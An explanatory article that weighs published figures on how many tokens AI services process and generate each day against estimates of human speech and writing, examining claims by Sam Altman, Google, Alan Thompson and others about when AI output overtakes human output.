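# How Much Text AI Generates Each Day Compared with Human Speech and Writing

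## Altman's 2024 claim and the units behind it

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. Companies run these models as services that reply to text sent by people or other programs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has sold access to such models since 2020. It and its competitors occasionally publish how much text their models handle, and the totals are now large enough that people compare them with how much language humans produce.

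In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "OpenAI now generates about 100 billion words per day" and that all the people on Earth generate about 100 trillion. *OpenAI generates 100 billion daily words, says Sam Altman* (2024), an Indian news agency report published by Telangana Today on 10 February, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "need more GPUs" (the chips that run AI models) to reach the human level.

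The $7 trillion figure came from a Wall Street Journal report that week, which cited unnamed sources. It said Altman wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a project in which OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build chip factories. Fortune (2024) relayed that this sum dwarfed the existing semiconductor industry. Gulf News' *OpenAI generating 100 billion words per day, says CEO Sam Altman* puts worldwide chip sales for the previous year at $527 billion, so the reported sum equaled about nine to thirteen years of sales at that level. In that context, the human total served as a target, showing how far OpenAI could still grow if it had the hardware. Altman didn't explain how he arrived at either word count.

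### Words, tokens, and what gets counted

Models do not read and write in words. They use tokens, which are short strings of characters: a common word like "the" is usually one token, while a long or rare word may break into three or four. In English a token averages about 0.8 of a word, so 100 words make about 125 tokens. All the conversions below use that rate. The AI writer Alan D. Thompson (2026), who keeps a running tally of model output, uses 0.75 instead, which makes any total converted from words about 7% larger in tokens. That is a small difference next to the others in this subject. (Program code and many languages other than English take more tokens for the same content, so no single rate is right for everything a model writes.)

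The difference between input and output is much bigger. If someone pastes in a 4,000-word document and asks for a 200-word summary, the model reads about 5,000 tokens and generates about 250. Its output share, meaning generated tokens as a percentage of the 5,250 tokens processed, is just under 5%. If the model first generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning that the user never sees, the output share rises to 31%, although the user still gets the same 200 words.

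OpenAI bills input and output tokens separately. *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), its announcement of a small, cheap model, lists prices of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. Public statements rarely make this distinction. Thompson reads "generated" as output only and "processed" as input plus output. That seems the natural reading, but it is his own convention, and the companies have not promised to follow it.

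Both of Altman's numbers are flows, meaning amounts per day or per year. They do not show the stock, which is how much text has accumulated, or how much of each day's production anyone keeps. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day and keeps them all has a stock of 365,000 words after a year, while someone who speaks 1,000 words a day has the same flow but no stock unless somebody records the words.

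### The claim worked through

At 0.8 words per token, 100 billion words is about 125 billion tokens. OpenAI says a million tokens is roughly 2,500 book pages, so its daily output in early 2024 would be a little over 310 million pages. The 100 billion words are 0.1% of 100 trillion words.

The OpenAI side of the ratio looks plausible. *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (Willison, 2024) relays the company's August 2024 statement that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous November. That implies more than 100 million weekly users around the time of Altman's post. For 100 million people, 100 billion words a day is 1,000 words each, or several medium-length answers. This is high for people who may open ChatGPT only once a week, but OpenAI also sells its models to other companies, whose software sends requests all day. Altman did not say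 whether his count included that use, though "OpenAI generates" suggests that it did.

If 8 billion people produce 100 trillion words a day, the average is 12,500 words each, infants included. That is a reasonable amount of speech. It takes about 83 minutes at 150 words a minute, and it is close to the roughly 13,000 words a day that researchers have found in recordings. Typing that much at 40 words a minute would take more than five hours a day, and that would have to be the average across everyone alive, including those who cannot read. So the 100 trillion must be mostly speech, whatever Altman had in mind, and human writing is a fairly small part of it. His 0.1% compares text written by models with words that people mostly said aloud. Measured against human writing alone, OpenAI's share would already have been larger in 2024.

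People who repeated the claim often changed its units. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Shares Firm's Epic Performance Statistics*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, got the 0.1% right but described the 100 billion as words "processed" by the company, which would include everything users typed or pasted. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from the research group Epoch AI, attributes to Altman a figure of 100 billion *tokens* a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

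Epoch AI concluded that training a model and running it for a year take computation of the same order. That conclusion holds when Altman's words are converted to tokens, but it might not hold when input is counted. Epoch AI assumed that a modern model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, each requiring about three times as much computation as a token read or written in use. One training run then takes as much computation as 30 trillion tokens of use, close to OpenAI's 36 trillion for the year. Converting words to tokens raises the 36 trillion by about a quarter, to about 46 trillion, which is still of the same order. But running a model also means reading the input, which Altman's figure, taken literally, leaves out. Under Thompson's working assumption of three input tokens for every output token, OpenAI would have processed four times as many tokens, about 183 trillion a year, and a year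 of use would take around six times as much computation as the training run. Epoch AI called its own calculation naive, and its main argument rests on other grounds.

### OpenAI's own series

Nearly three years earlier, OpenAI had published a comparable number in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (25 March 2021): "we currently generate an average of 4.5 billion words per day." More than 300 applications were then running on GPT-3, the language model that the company sold to developers. Altman also used the verb "generate," so the two figures probably count the same thing. Output rose about 22-fold between the two statements, or roughly threefold a year. If growth had continued at that pace, OpenAI would reach 100 trillion words a day around the middle of 2030.

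On 23 July 2024, five days after the launch of GPT-4o mini, Altman wrote on X that the model was "processing more than 200B tokens per day"; *Output per frontier AI model*, a page on Thompson's website, quotes the post. This figure is not directly comparable with the 125 billion tokens a day that the whole company was generating in February, because "processing" includes input. If a quarter of the tokens were output, GPT-4o mini was generating about 50 billion tokens, or 40 billion words, a day, which is well below the company's total five months earlier.

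OpenAI continued to measure its developer business this way. In August 2024 it announced that use of its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) had doubled since GPT-4o mini came out. According to Willison, this meant that the number of tokens processed had doubled. Generated and processed tokens are easily confused, as Thompson's own chart shows. It lists 6 billion for 2021, 200 billion for 2024 and 12 trillion for 2025 in a single row of tokens per day, although the 2021 figure is for generated text and Thompson elsewhere treats "processed" as a total.

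| Date | Whose output | What the figure counts | Figure as stated | In tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | OpenAI | Generated | 4.5 billion words | about 5.6 billion |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | Generated | 100 billion words | about 125 billion |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini alone | Processed | over 200 billion tokens | over 200 billion, output unknown |
| December 2025 | "An AI company" | Generated | about 10 trillion tokens | about 10 trillion |

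### Altman's later versions

The last row comes from one of several times Altman returned to the comparison. In August 2025, a week after the troubled launch of GPT-5, he had dinner with a small group of reporters in San Francisco. He told them that ChatGPT would produce more words a day than all humans do "at some point, if we stay on our growth rate." Axios' *Sam Altman* includes the remark alongside his prediction that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. The prediction about words is narrower than the 2024 post because it covers only ChatGPT, not all of OpenAI, and looser because it depends on continued growth and gives no date.

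Altman gave numbers that December, when Kantrowitz (2025) interviewed him at OpenAI's headquarters for *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*. *Sam Altman's Explanation*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes the passage, which came up in a discussion of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments. Altman supposed that an AI company might be generating "something on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day" from its frontier models. He said the real number was higher, though he did not think anyone had reached a quadrillion. He then supposed that 8 billion people each put out an average of 20,000 tokens a day. He said a single company's models would come to produce more than all of humanity, "and then 10 times that, and then 100 times that."

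Multiplying Altman's figures gives a human total of 160 trillion tokens a day, and 10 trillion is about 6% of that. Altman did not do this calculation himself, and he hedged more than most people who have quoted him. He called the numbers "horribly rough", said the human ones were probably "totally wrong", and described the exercise as "in some sense" a "really silly comparison". He also said, unprompted, that a fair comparison would count only the tokens a company's models output, not the tokens they consume.

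In Altman's figures, the AI share rose sixtyfold in 22 months, from 0.1% to 6%, and it would have reached 8% if he had not also raised his estimate of human output. That estimate went from an implied 12,500 words per person per day in 2024 to 20,000 tokens, or 16,000 words, and he gave no reason for the increase. AI output rose 80-fold, from 125 billion tokens a day to 10 trillion, but this increase should be treated with caution. The later figure was for "an AI company", which may or may not have been OpenAI. Also, by late 2025 many models wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, which by Thompson's estimate takes 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query. Some of the growth is therefore text that nobody was meant to read, whereas in early 2024 nearly everything OpenAI's models generated was an answer to somebody.

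The human figure has also changed as others have repeated it. In the notes to his chart, Thompson at one point puts human output at 20,000 *words* a day for each of 8 billion people, which he converts to 213 trillion tokens. If he took the 20,000 from Altman, changing the unit from tokens to words raised the estimate of human output by a third.

At an OpenAI business event in June 2026, Altman gave another average, this time for how many tokens people use. He recalled that six and a half years earlier the company's heaviest user had used 100,000 tokens a month. That is now "about the per capita average in the world", The American Bazaar quotes him as saying, while today's heaviest user uses about 100 billion. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* both report the contrast between the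 two heaviest users, a millionfold increase. A monthly total of 100 billion tokens is about 3.3 billion a day, more than half the daily output of all OpenAI's models in March 2021, though the tokens "used" presumably include input.

The per-person average is harder to believe. At 100,000 tokens a month each, 8.3 billion people would account for about 27 trillion tokens a day, and Google alone had reported processing nearly four times that much the month before. Either Altman's average was far too low, or he was counting something narrower than Google was.

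## How many tokens AI services process and generate

Google has published the most complete series of token counts since 2024. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. That last figure is about 107 trillion a day over a 30-day month. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* adds monthly counts of 980 trillion in mid-2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the tokens Google says its models "process" very likely include both input and output.

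Google also gives investors a narrower number, the tokens its models process "via direct API use by our customers". Google (2025) put it at 7 billion a minute in October 2025. It had passed 10 billion by Google's *Q4 earnings call* and 16 billion by Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, relays a figure of over 22 billion for the second quarter of 2026 from Google's July earnings. In *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (2026), the developer Andrew O'Shei relays the newest figure, nearly 32 billion, from an October 2026 post by Pichai on X.

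Figures for other companies are scarcer and mostly secondhand. Huxiu relays figures of over 15 billion tokens a minute through OpenAI's API in April 2026 and 180 trillion a day for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. The same essay gives two totals for China as a whole, 140 trillion tokens a day and a later figure of more than 500 trillion. Hale (2026) also reports the first in *Today, the token economy is emerging*, and TechNode reports the second in *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

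| Date | Whose tokens | What the figure counts | Figure as stated | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google | Processed, all products | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 trillion |
| May 2025 | Google | Processed, all products | about 480 trillion a month | 16 trillion |
| Mid-2025 | Google | Processed, all products | 980 trillion a month | 33 trillion |
| October 2025 | Google | Processed, all products | over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 trillion |
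| May 2026 | Google | Processed, all products | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 trillion |
| October 2025 | Google | Processed, API only | 7 billion a minute | 10 trillion |
| February 2026 | Google | Processed, API only | over 10 billion a minute | 14 trillion |
| April 2026 | Google | Processed, API only | over 16 billion a minute | 23 trillion |
| May 2026 | Google | Processed, API only | about 19 billion a minute | 27 trillion |
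| July 2026 | Google | Processed, API only | over 22 billion a minute | 32 trillion |
| October 2026 | Google | Processed, API only | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 trillion |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Processed, API only | over 15 billion a minute | 22 trillion |
| August 2026 (as reported) | ByteDance | Model use, scope unclear | 180 trillion a day | 180 trillion |
| End of 2025 | China | Model calls, scope unclear | 100 trillion a day | 100 trillion |
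| March 2026 | China | Model calls, scope unclear | 140 trillion a day | 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | China | Model calls, scope unclear | over 500 trillion a day | 500 trillion |

Anthropic does not appear to have published a total. Microsoft has disclosed that it expected more than 250 customers to process over a trillion tokens each in a year, according to *Google's 52x AI Growth* by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026). That implies at least 0.7 trillion tokens a day, but the actual total could be far higher. Google had over 375 such customers in May 2026, which by the same reasoning implies at least about 1 trillion a day, yet its API was then processing 27 trillion. In an earlier post, *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, written when Google was processing about 33 trillion a day, Tunguz assumed 5 to 10 trillion a day for Anthropic and OpenAI, without a disclosure from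 either.

The Chinese total rose 40% in the first quarter of 2026, then more than tripled in the second. Agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps) and better models may explain some of this jump. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had. The jump could also come from a wider definition of what counts.

### What the totals include

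Google processed 27 trillion tokens a day through its API in May 2026 and 107 trillion in total, including the API, Search, the Gemini chatbot and its office software. OpenAI's figure of 22 trillion a day covers only its API and leaves out ChatGPT, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's total, which is five times as large. Google's API was processing 23 trillion a day in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's.

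Huxiu suspects that a mismatch of this kind explains the apparent Chinese lead. ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day exceeds the American companies' combined API figures, yet its model business was earning about $4 billion a year in July 2026, against more than $40 billion for OpenAI. If the 180 trillion covers all of ByteDance's products, it should be compared with Google's 107 trillion. Huxiu also suggests that Chinese providers sell slower, cheaper tokens in bulk, while American ones charge more for fast responses. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has published the breakdown needed to distinguish them.

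About 80 trillion of Google's daily tokens came from outside the API. Many of them were probably used for work that no user requested. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users, most of whom had only typed a search. If all 80 trillion tokens went to those users, each would account for about 32,000 tokens a day, or 26,000 words. Hardly anyone reads that much from Google in a day, so most of the tokens must be something other than text shown to users.

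O’Shei makes this point about the API series too, saying that a significant part of the 32 billion tokens a minute comes from Google sending its own Search and Workspace queries through Gemini. But on earlier earnings calls, Google described the count as covering only customers' direct use. Unless Google has since changed the definition, his objection applies only to the all-products total.

Much of the input is text the model has already read. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent must resend the whole task history at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 20 steps, each of which generates 500 tokens and brings back 500 tokens of results. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the second 11,000 and the last 29,000. In total, the model reads 390,000 tokens and generates 10,000, although the task involves only about 30,000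 tokens of distinct text. Providers can store earlier computation and charge less for repeated text. When Epoch AI estimated what coding work costs, it assumed that 80% of input tokens qualified for this discount. The companies do not say whether their totals include the discounted tokens.

Hidden reasoning also inflates the output token count. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Models also process images, audio and video as tokens, and Google does not separate these from text, so even an exact count of its tokens would not give a reliable word count.

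Adding the figures together could also count the same token more than once. ByteDance's 180 trillion is presumably part of China's 500 trillion. It would be 36% of the total, and Huxiu doubts that the remaining 64% is enough for Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu, DeepSeek and others, which is another sign that the two counts may differ in scope. In 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu tested a model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and the model used more than 23 trillion tokens there in under a week. OpenRouter, Zhipu and whoever compiles the national total could each count those tokens.

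### Computing effort or demand

When Google announced 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort, not use. If a new model uses 17 times as many tokens per request, the total can grow 17-fold even if the same people ask the same questions. The Decoder also noted that growth had slowed, with the monthly total rising by 320 trillion since June after a gain of 500 trillion between May and June. Growth later picked up again, averaging about 270 trillion more each month until May 2026. O'Shei adds that when a cloud company is its own largest customer, its totals depend on product design as much as on market demand.

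Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for how widely people are adopting AI. Some economists seem to agree, if only for lack of a better measure. *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (Rosalsky, 2026) reports that they have begun using tokens to track AI's spread through the economy. The comparison with electricity makes some sense for API tokens, because customers pay for them by the unit and presumably get some value from the 27 trillion they buy each day. It is weaker for search summaries, which appear whether or not anyone wants them.

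A figure from Google also weakens The Decoder's objection, at least for the following year. Between May 2025 and May 2026, daily requests in the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold, while the company's total tokens grew just under sevenfold. If longer reasoning had driven the increase, tokens should have grown much faster than requests. But the app is only one product, and use of Google's agents and search features could have grown at a different rate.

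Revenue has grown more slowly than token counts. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, processed 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January, while its annualized revenue rose about fivefold between February and August, from roughly $150 million to over $800 million. Google's API volume rose about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026, while revenue for its whole cloud business roughly doubled. Falling costs explain part of the gap. Google told investors in early 2026 that it had cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78%, and customers use cheaper tokens for tasks they wouldn't have paid for at the old price. Token counts do respond to demand, but a tenfold rise in tokens doesn't mean customers value AI ten times as much.

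### From processed tokens to generated ones

Measuring how much text AI writes requires knowing what share of tokens are output, and none of these companies publishes that share. To estimate how many output tokens the world's chips could serve, Epoch AI modeled three kinds of request, each generating 1,000 tokens. General use had 8,000 tokens of input, so output was 1,000 of 9,000 tokens, or 11%. Two kinds of agent work had 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input, for output shares of about 4% and 1%. These figures are modeling assumptions, but some data supports them. In OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens of real traffic, requests averaged about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, an output share of about 12%. For agents writing code, OpenRouter and the testing firm Artificial Analysis both found average inputs of around 25,000 tokens.

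OpenRouter's 12% is the closest figure to a measured output share, but it comes from developers, who send longer inputs than people chatting with a bot. Thompson's working assumption of three input tokens per output token gives an output share of 25%. That could fit short questions with long answers, especially when the model reasons before answering.

Output's share of all tokens depends more on the mix of requests than on the typical request, because long requests contain most of the tokens. For example, a service might handle nine chat requests, each with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, and one agent request with 128,000 in and 1,000 out. Output is 33% of the tokens in each chat but just under 4% of the tokens in all ten requests, because the agent request accounts for nine-tenths of the total. As agents spread, a company's overall output share could therefore fall even if ordinary conversations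 do not change.

| Processed tokens per day | Generated at 4% | Generated at 11% | Generated at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2026: 107 trillion | 4 trillion | 12 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Google API, October 2026: 46 trillion | 2 trillion | 5 trillion | 12 trillion |
| OpenAI API, April 2026: 22 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 5 trillion |
| ByteDance, August 2026: 180 trillion | 7 trillion | 20 trillion | 45 trillion |
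| China, June 2026: 500 trillion | 20 trillion | 55 trillion | 125 trillion |

For Google, 12 trillion generated tokens a day seems a reasonable middle figure. Epoch AI got nearly the same number by applying its ratio of 8,000 input tokens to 1,000 output tokens to Google's traffic, though it noted that many requests are presumably searches with short inputs, which would raise the output share. At 0.8 words per token, the range of 4 to 27 trillion tokens is about 3 to 21 trillion words. The previous December, Altman had supposed that "an AI company" generated 10 trillion tokens a day. For OpenAI's API to generate that many without ChatGPT, nearly half of its tokens would have to be output.

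Estimates of how much text AI generates depend heavily on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees, for example, used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. Epoch AI assumed 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens and estimated that about 1 million tokens were generated per employee per day. If output made up 25% of the total, the figure would be 6 million. Even 1 million tokens is about 800,000 words, many times what a person could read in a working day, so most of Meta's generated text must go to other programs or go unread.

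### The estimate of 5 billion tokens a second

In November 2026, Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, reported a worldwide rate of 5 billion AI tokens a second, rising to about 317 billion by 2030. The numbers come from *Sandisk Tokenomics 2030*, a study by Sandisk, which makes flash memory and sells it to data centers. More tokens mean more data to store, so Sandisk benefits if customers and investors expect rapid growth. Vitale (2026), in *Sandisk*, describes the 2030 figure as a theoretical ceiling, so it estimates the most AI systems could generate, not how much people will ask for.

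The figure of 317 billion tokens a second is also less precise than it looks. It adds up to about 10 quintillion tokens a year (a quintillion is a million trillion), so it seems to be a round annual total divided by the number of seconds in a year. Cristiano Amon, chief executive of Qualcomm, seems to have calculated an estimate the same way in June 2026. Digital Today reports that he put world use at 31.7 billion tokens every 10 seconds, which is about 100 quadrillion a year. He expected the total to rise 40-fold by 2030, but Qualcomm sells chips, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast.

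Sandisk's present-day figure closely matches an estimate with a clearer basis. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, which Epoch AI converted to about 5 billion a second. Sandisk may have used that estimate or reached the same rate independently. Exponential View's number counts tokens *processed*, but the headline of Amir's article uses the word "generate". If the world generated 5 billion tokens a second, then even if output made up 25% of the tokens processed, the total processed would be 20 billion a second, or about 1,700 trillion a day, which is far above the published company and national figures.

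At 5 billion tokens a second, the world processes 432 trillion a day. Other estimates from 2026 are lower. Amon's estimate is equivalent to 274 trillion a day, and the investor site I/O Fund puts the total near 370 trillion. Goldman Sachs expects use to grow 24-fold to 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030, which implies a starting point of about 167 trillion a day. That is hard to reconcile with Google's 107 trillion, because it would leave only 60 trillion for everyone else.

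All four worldwide estimates are lower than the June figure for China alone. China's daily 500 trillion tokens and Google's 107 trillion should overlap very little, because Google offers few of its services in China. Together they come to about 7 billion tokens a second, without counting OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Either the Chinese total includes activity that the worldwide estimates leave out, or those estimates were already too low by the middle of 2026. The second explanation seems at least partly true, since a reader's comment on Epoch AI's article dates the Exponential View estimate to the first quarter, when China's total was still 140 trillion or less.

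If the figure of 5 billion tokens a second counts processed tokens, AI generates about 17 trillion tokens a day if output makes up 4% of them, 48 trillion at 11% and 108 trillion at 25%. Using the combined Chinese and Google figures instead gives a range of 24 to 152 trillion.

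## How much people speak and write, and whether AI has overtaken them

Whether AI now produces more language than people depends on which human words one counts. Much of what people write goes to one person or a small group, and by the estimates below, people's speech is roughly 100 to 270 times the volume of public text. The evidence for speech is much better than for writing.

### Speech

The best measurements of how much people speak come from recorders worn during the day. *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl, Vazire and colleagues, 2007) used data from 396 university students in the United States and Mexico. Each student's recorder switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the student couldn't tell when. The researchers counted the words each wearer spoke and scaled the count up to 17 waking hours. Women averaged 16,215 words a day and men 15,669. An earlier estimate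 by the linguist Mark Liberman was about half as high, but it came from tape recorders that participants could turn off.

In *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with 2,197 new participants aged 10 to 94, from the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. This time men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349.

Someone who speaks 3,200 words across 400 half-minute recordings averages 8 words per recording, which scales to 960 words an hour, or 16,320 over a 17-hour waking day. The average participant supplied less than three hours of recordings, so individual totals are rough. A few exceeded 120,000 words a day, which would mean talking at nearly 120 words a minute from waking to sleeping. Such errors should mostly average out over 2,197 people, but an error in the assumed waking hours would not. The 17 hours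 assume seven hours of sleep, the minimum that doctors recommend for adults. If people sleep eight hours, the average falls by about 6%.

Mehl first assumed the lower average was a mistake. He and Valeria Pfeifer then plotted the 22 samples by year and found that daily speech fell by 338 words each year between 2005 and 2019. In *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), Mehl said the decline was steeper among people under 25 (452 words a year) than among older people (314).

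The published summaries of this decline are slightly inconsistent. Fortune (2026) reports a drop of 28%, from 15,959 words to 12,792, but the drop between those two numbers is 20%. A decline of 338 words a year over fourteen years would also total about 4,700 words, not 3,200. Probably 12,792 is the average of all 22 samples and the 2019 level was lower. Ynetnews' *A quiet crisis?* puts the 2019 level at about 12,000. Nobody has data after 2019, but another seven years at the same rate would bring the average below 10,000.

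If each of the world's 8.3 billion people speaks 12,700 words a day, the daily total is about 105 trillion words, or 132 trillion tokens. At 10,000 words each, the total is 104 trillion tokens. Both estimates apply data from a mostly American sample, with no children under 10, to the whole world. Mehl would not assume the decline holds outside Western countries.

### Private writing

No one has measured private writing the way Mehl measured speech, so estimates start from message counts. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since revised with data up to 2024) reports that Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020. A sample of 6 million WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words each. At that length, the apps carried 566 billion words a day, or about 70 for every person alive.

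Villalobos and colleagues made an error in converting words to tokens. They turned 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, apparently by multiplying by 0.8. But 0.8 is their figure for words per token, so they should have divided, which gives about 7 tokens. Their total of 165 trillion tokens a year should therefore be about 258 trillion, or 0.7 trillion a day. The corrected total still leaves out WeChat, Telegram, ordinary text messages and any growth since 2020.

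Email may account for more text. People and companies receive more than 300 billion emails a day, most of them probably mass mailings. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% are unique and that these average 50 words, and they estimate a total of 625 trillion tokens a year, or 1.7 trillion a day. Here they correctly divide by 0.8 to convert words to tokens. The 10% is a guess, and some unique emails are receipts and alerts that no person wrote.

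Messages and email together come to about 2.4 trillion tokens a day, or around 230 words per person. Even if the true figure is several times higher, it is small compared with speech.

### Public text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of public text to the internet in 2024, or 0.5 to 1.4 trillion a day, excluding AI-generated text. The range comes from user statistics for large platforms. Facebook, for example, has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month. At 60 tokens a post and 26 a comment, that is about 7 trillion tokens a year, though the paper gives 10 trillion. The yearly figures for Twitter, Instagram and Reddit are 1.5 trillion, 0.8 trillion and 0.075 trillion.

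The researchers estimate the amount of text on the whole web by dividing a platform's text by its share of web traffic. Facebook has 3.6% of traffic, so they multiply its text by about 28. They show this calculation for each platform's accumulated text, but not for the text added each year. Applying it to the yearly figures gives 17 trillion tokens a year if Reddit is typical of the web and about 280 trillion if Facebook is.

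That falls well short of the 500 trillion at the top of the published range. Adding the paper's 165 trillion tokens of instant messages gives roughly 180 to 445 trillion, which is close to that range. This suggests that the "uploaded" text includes private messages, though the match may be a coincidence. The estimate also covers closed platforms that search engines cannot read, so 0.5 to 1.4 trillion tokens a day is probably a high estimate of public text.

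Altman's 0.1% depends on which words OpenAI's output is compared with. OpenAI's 100 billion words a day also equaled 18% of the words in messages on Meta's apps, and about 9 to 25% of the text that people uploaded.

### Thompson's projected crossing

Thompson compares AI output with everything people say and write. He starts with 13,000 spoken words per person per day and adds 3,000 for "typing, writing, and other text creation". At his rate of 1.33 tokens per word, 8.3 billion people produce about 176 trillion tokens a day. In February 2026, he projected that the combined output of all AI models would pass that level by June 2026, and that a single company would pass it by January 2027.

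Thompson gives no source for his figure of 3,000 written words per person per day. At 40 words a minute, everyone alive, including small children, would have to type for 75 minutes a day to produce that much. Messages, email and uploaded text come to no more than about 370 words per person. Those counts omit office documents, schoolwork, handwriting, program code and other writing, but the omitted text would have to total about seven times the counted amount to reach 3,000 words. Removing the 3,000 words lowers Thompson's total for speech and writing by less than a fifth, but the figure matters much more when comparing AI with human writing alone.

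The June date follows from a simple extrapolation. Thompson's projection of 600 trillion output tokens a day for 2026 is ten times his estimate for the end of 2025, so he started from about 60 trillion. At tenfold growth a year, 60 trillion becomes 176 trillion in five and a half months. Thompson calls the tenfold multiplier "stylised" and chose it because the growth he had observed was even faster.

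His starting point also assumes that a quarter of processed tokens are output. To check that share, he compares the 10 trillion tokens OpenAI generates a day with the 1.3 quadrillion Google processes a month, and gets 23%. But this divides one company's output by another's total, so it isn't evidence of either company's output share.

According to mid-2026 disclosures, Google, China and OpenAI's API together processed about 629 trillion tokens a day. If output made up 4% of those tokens, the models generated about 25 trillion a day. At 11% they generated 69 trillion, and at 25% they generated 157 trillion. All three rough estimates are below the human figure of 176 trillion.

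| Human flow | Tokens per day | OpenAI's output in February 2024, by comparison | AI output in mid-2026 at an 11% output share, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and writing, Thompson's estimate | 176 trillion | 0.07% | 39% |
| Speech at 12,700 words per person | 132 trillion | 0.09% | 52% |
| Email, without duplicates | 1.7 trillion | 7% | 40 times as much |
| Messages on Meta's apps, 2020 | 0.7 trillion | 18% | about 100 times as much |
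| Text uploaded to the internet, 2024 | 0.5 to 1.4 trillion | 9 to 25% | 50 to 140 times as much |

With Thompson's human total, AI would have overtaken people by June only if output made up at least 28% of those 629 trillion tokens. If people speak 12,700 words a day and write only what the counts show, they produce a lower total of about 135 trillion tokens, and an output share of 22% would be enough. Output made up only 12% of OpenRouter's traffic, so AI probably had not overtaken people by June.

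The sum leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft, and models that people outside China run on their own machines. If 12% of the tokens AI processes are output, it would need to process about 1,130 trillion tokens a day to match even the lower human total. The omitted services and models would have to account for another 500 trillion, as much as China's entire total. That seems too much for mid-2026, although nobody has published the figures that would rule it out. The Chinese total may also be too high for this comparison, since its scope is unclear.

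On newer figures, AI comes closer to overtaking people. Google's API traffic grew by about 70%, or 19 trillion tokens a day, between May and October. If the rest of Google's traffic stayed the same, the combined AI total rises to about 650 trillion tokens a day. If all of Google's traffic grew as fast as the API, the total rises to about 700 trillion, and if 25% of those tokens are output, AI generates almost exactly Thompson's 176 trillion. If 11% are output, the two totals give only 71 to 77 trillion. Both totals use China's June figure, so the true October total was probably higher.

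If AI use keeps growing this fast, even a sixfold disagreement about the share of processed tokens that are output changes the date when AI matches Thompson's human total by only about a year. AI would match that total at 1,600 trillion processed tokens a day if the output share is 11%, or at 4,400 trillion if it is 4%. Google's total grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026. If the mid-2026 sum grows at that rate, it will reach the first level around the end of 2026 and the second in mid-2027.

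A harder problem is that Thompson's AI total includes the models' hidden reasoning, while his human total, as he notes, "excludes thinking". The two are hard to make comparable because no company reports how much of its output is hidden reasoning, and no one can measure people's inner speech. If only a tenth of the 69 trillion tokens were text meant for a reader, AI would be producing about 7 trillion tokens a day, which is around 5% of human speech but still at least five times the text that people upload.

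### ARK's claim about writing

ARK Invest, an American investment firm, claims more narrowly that AI passed the yearly total of human writing in 2025. Its chart shows words written since 1500 on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase. Accounts of the chart's numbers conflict. GPTProto's *What does it mean when humans have spent 500 years writing*, a post from a company that sells access to AI models, puts the human line at about 50 trillion words and AI at over 100 trillion words a year by 2030. Another figure in circulation, 200,000 trillion human words a year, is 4,000 times GPTProto's human figure.

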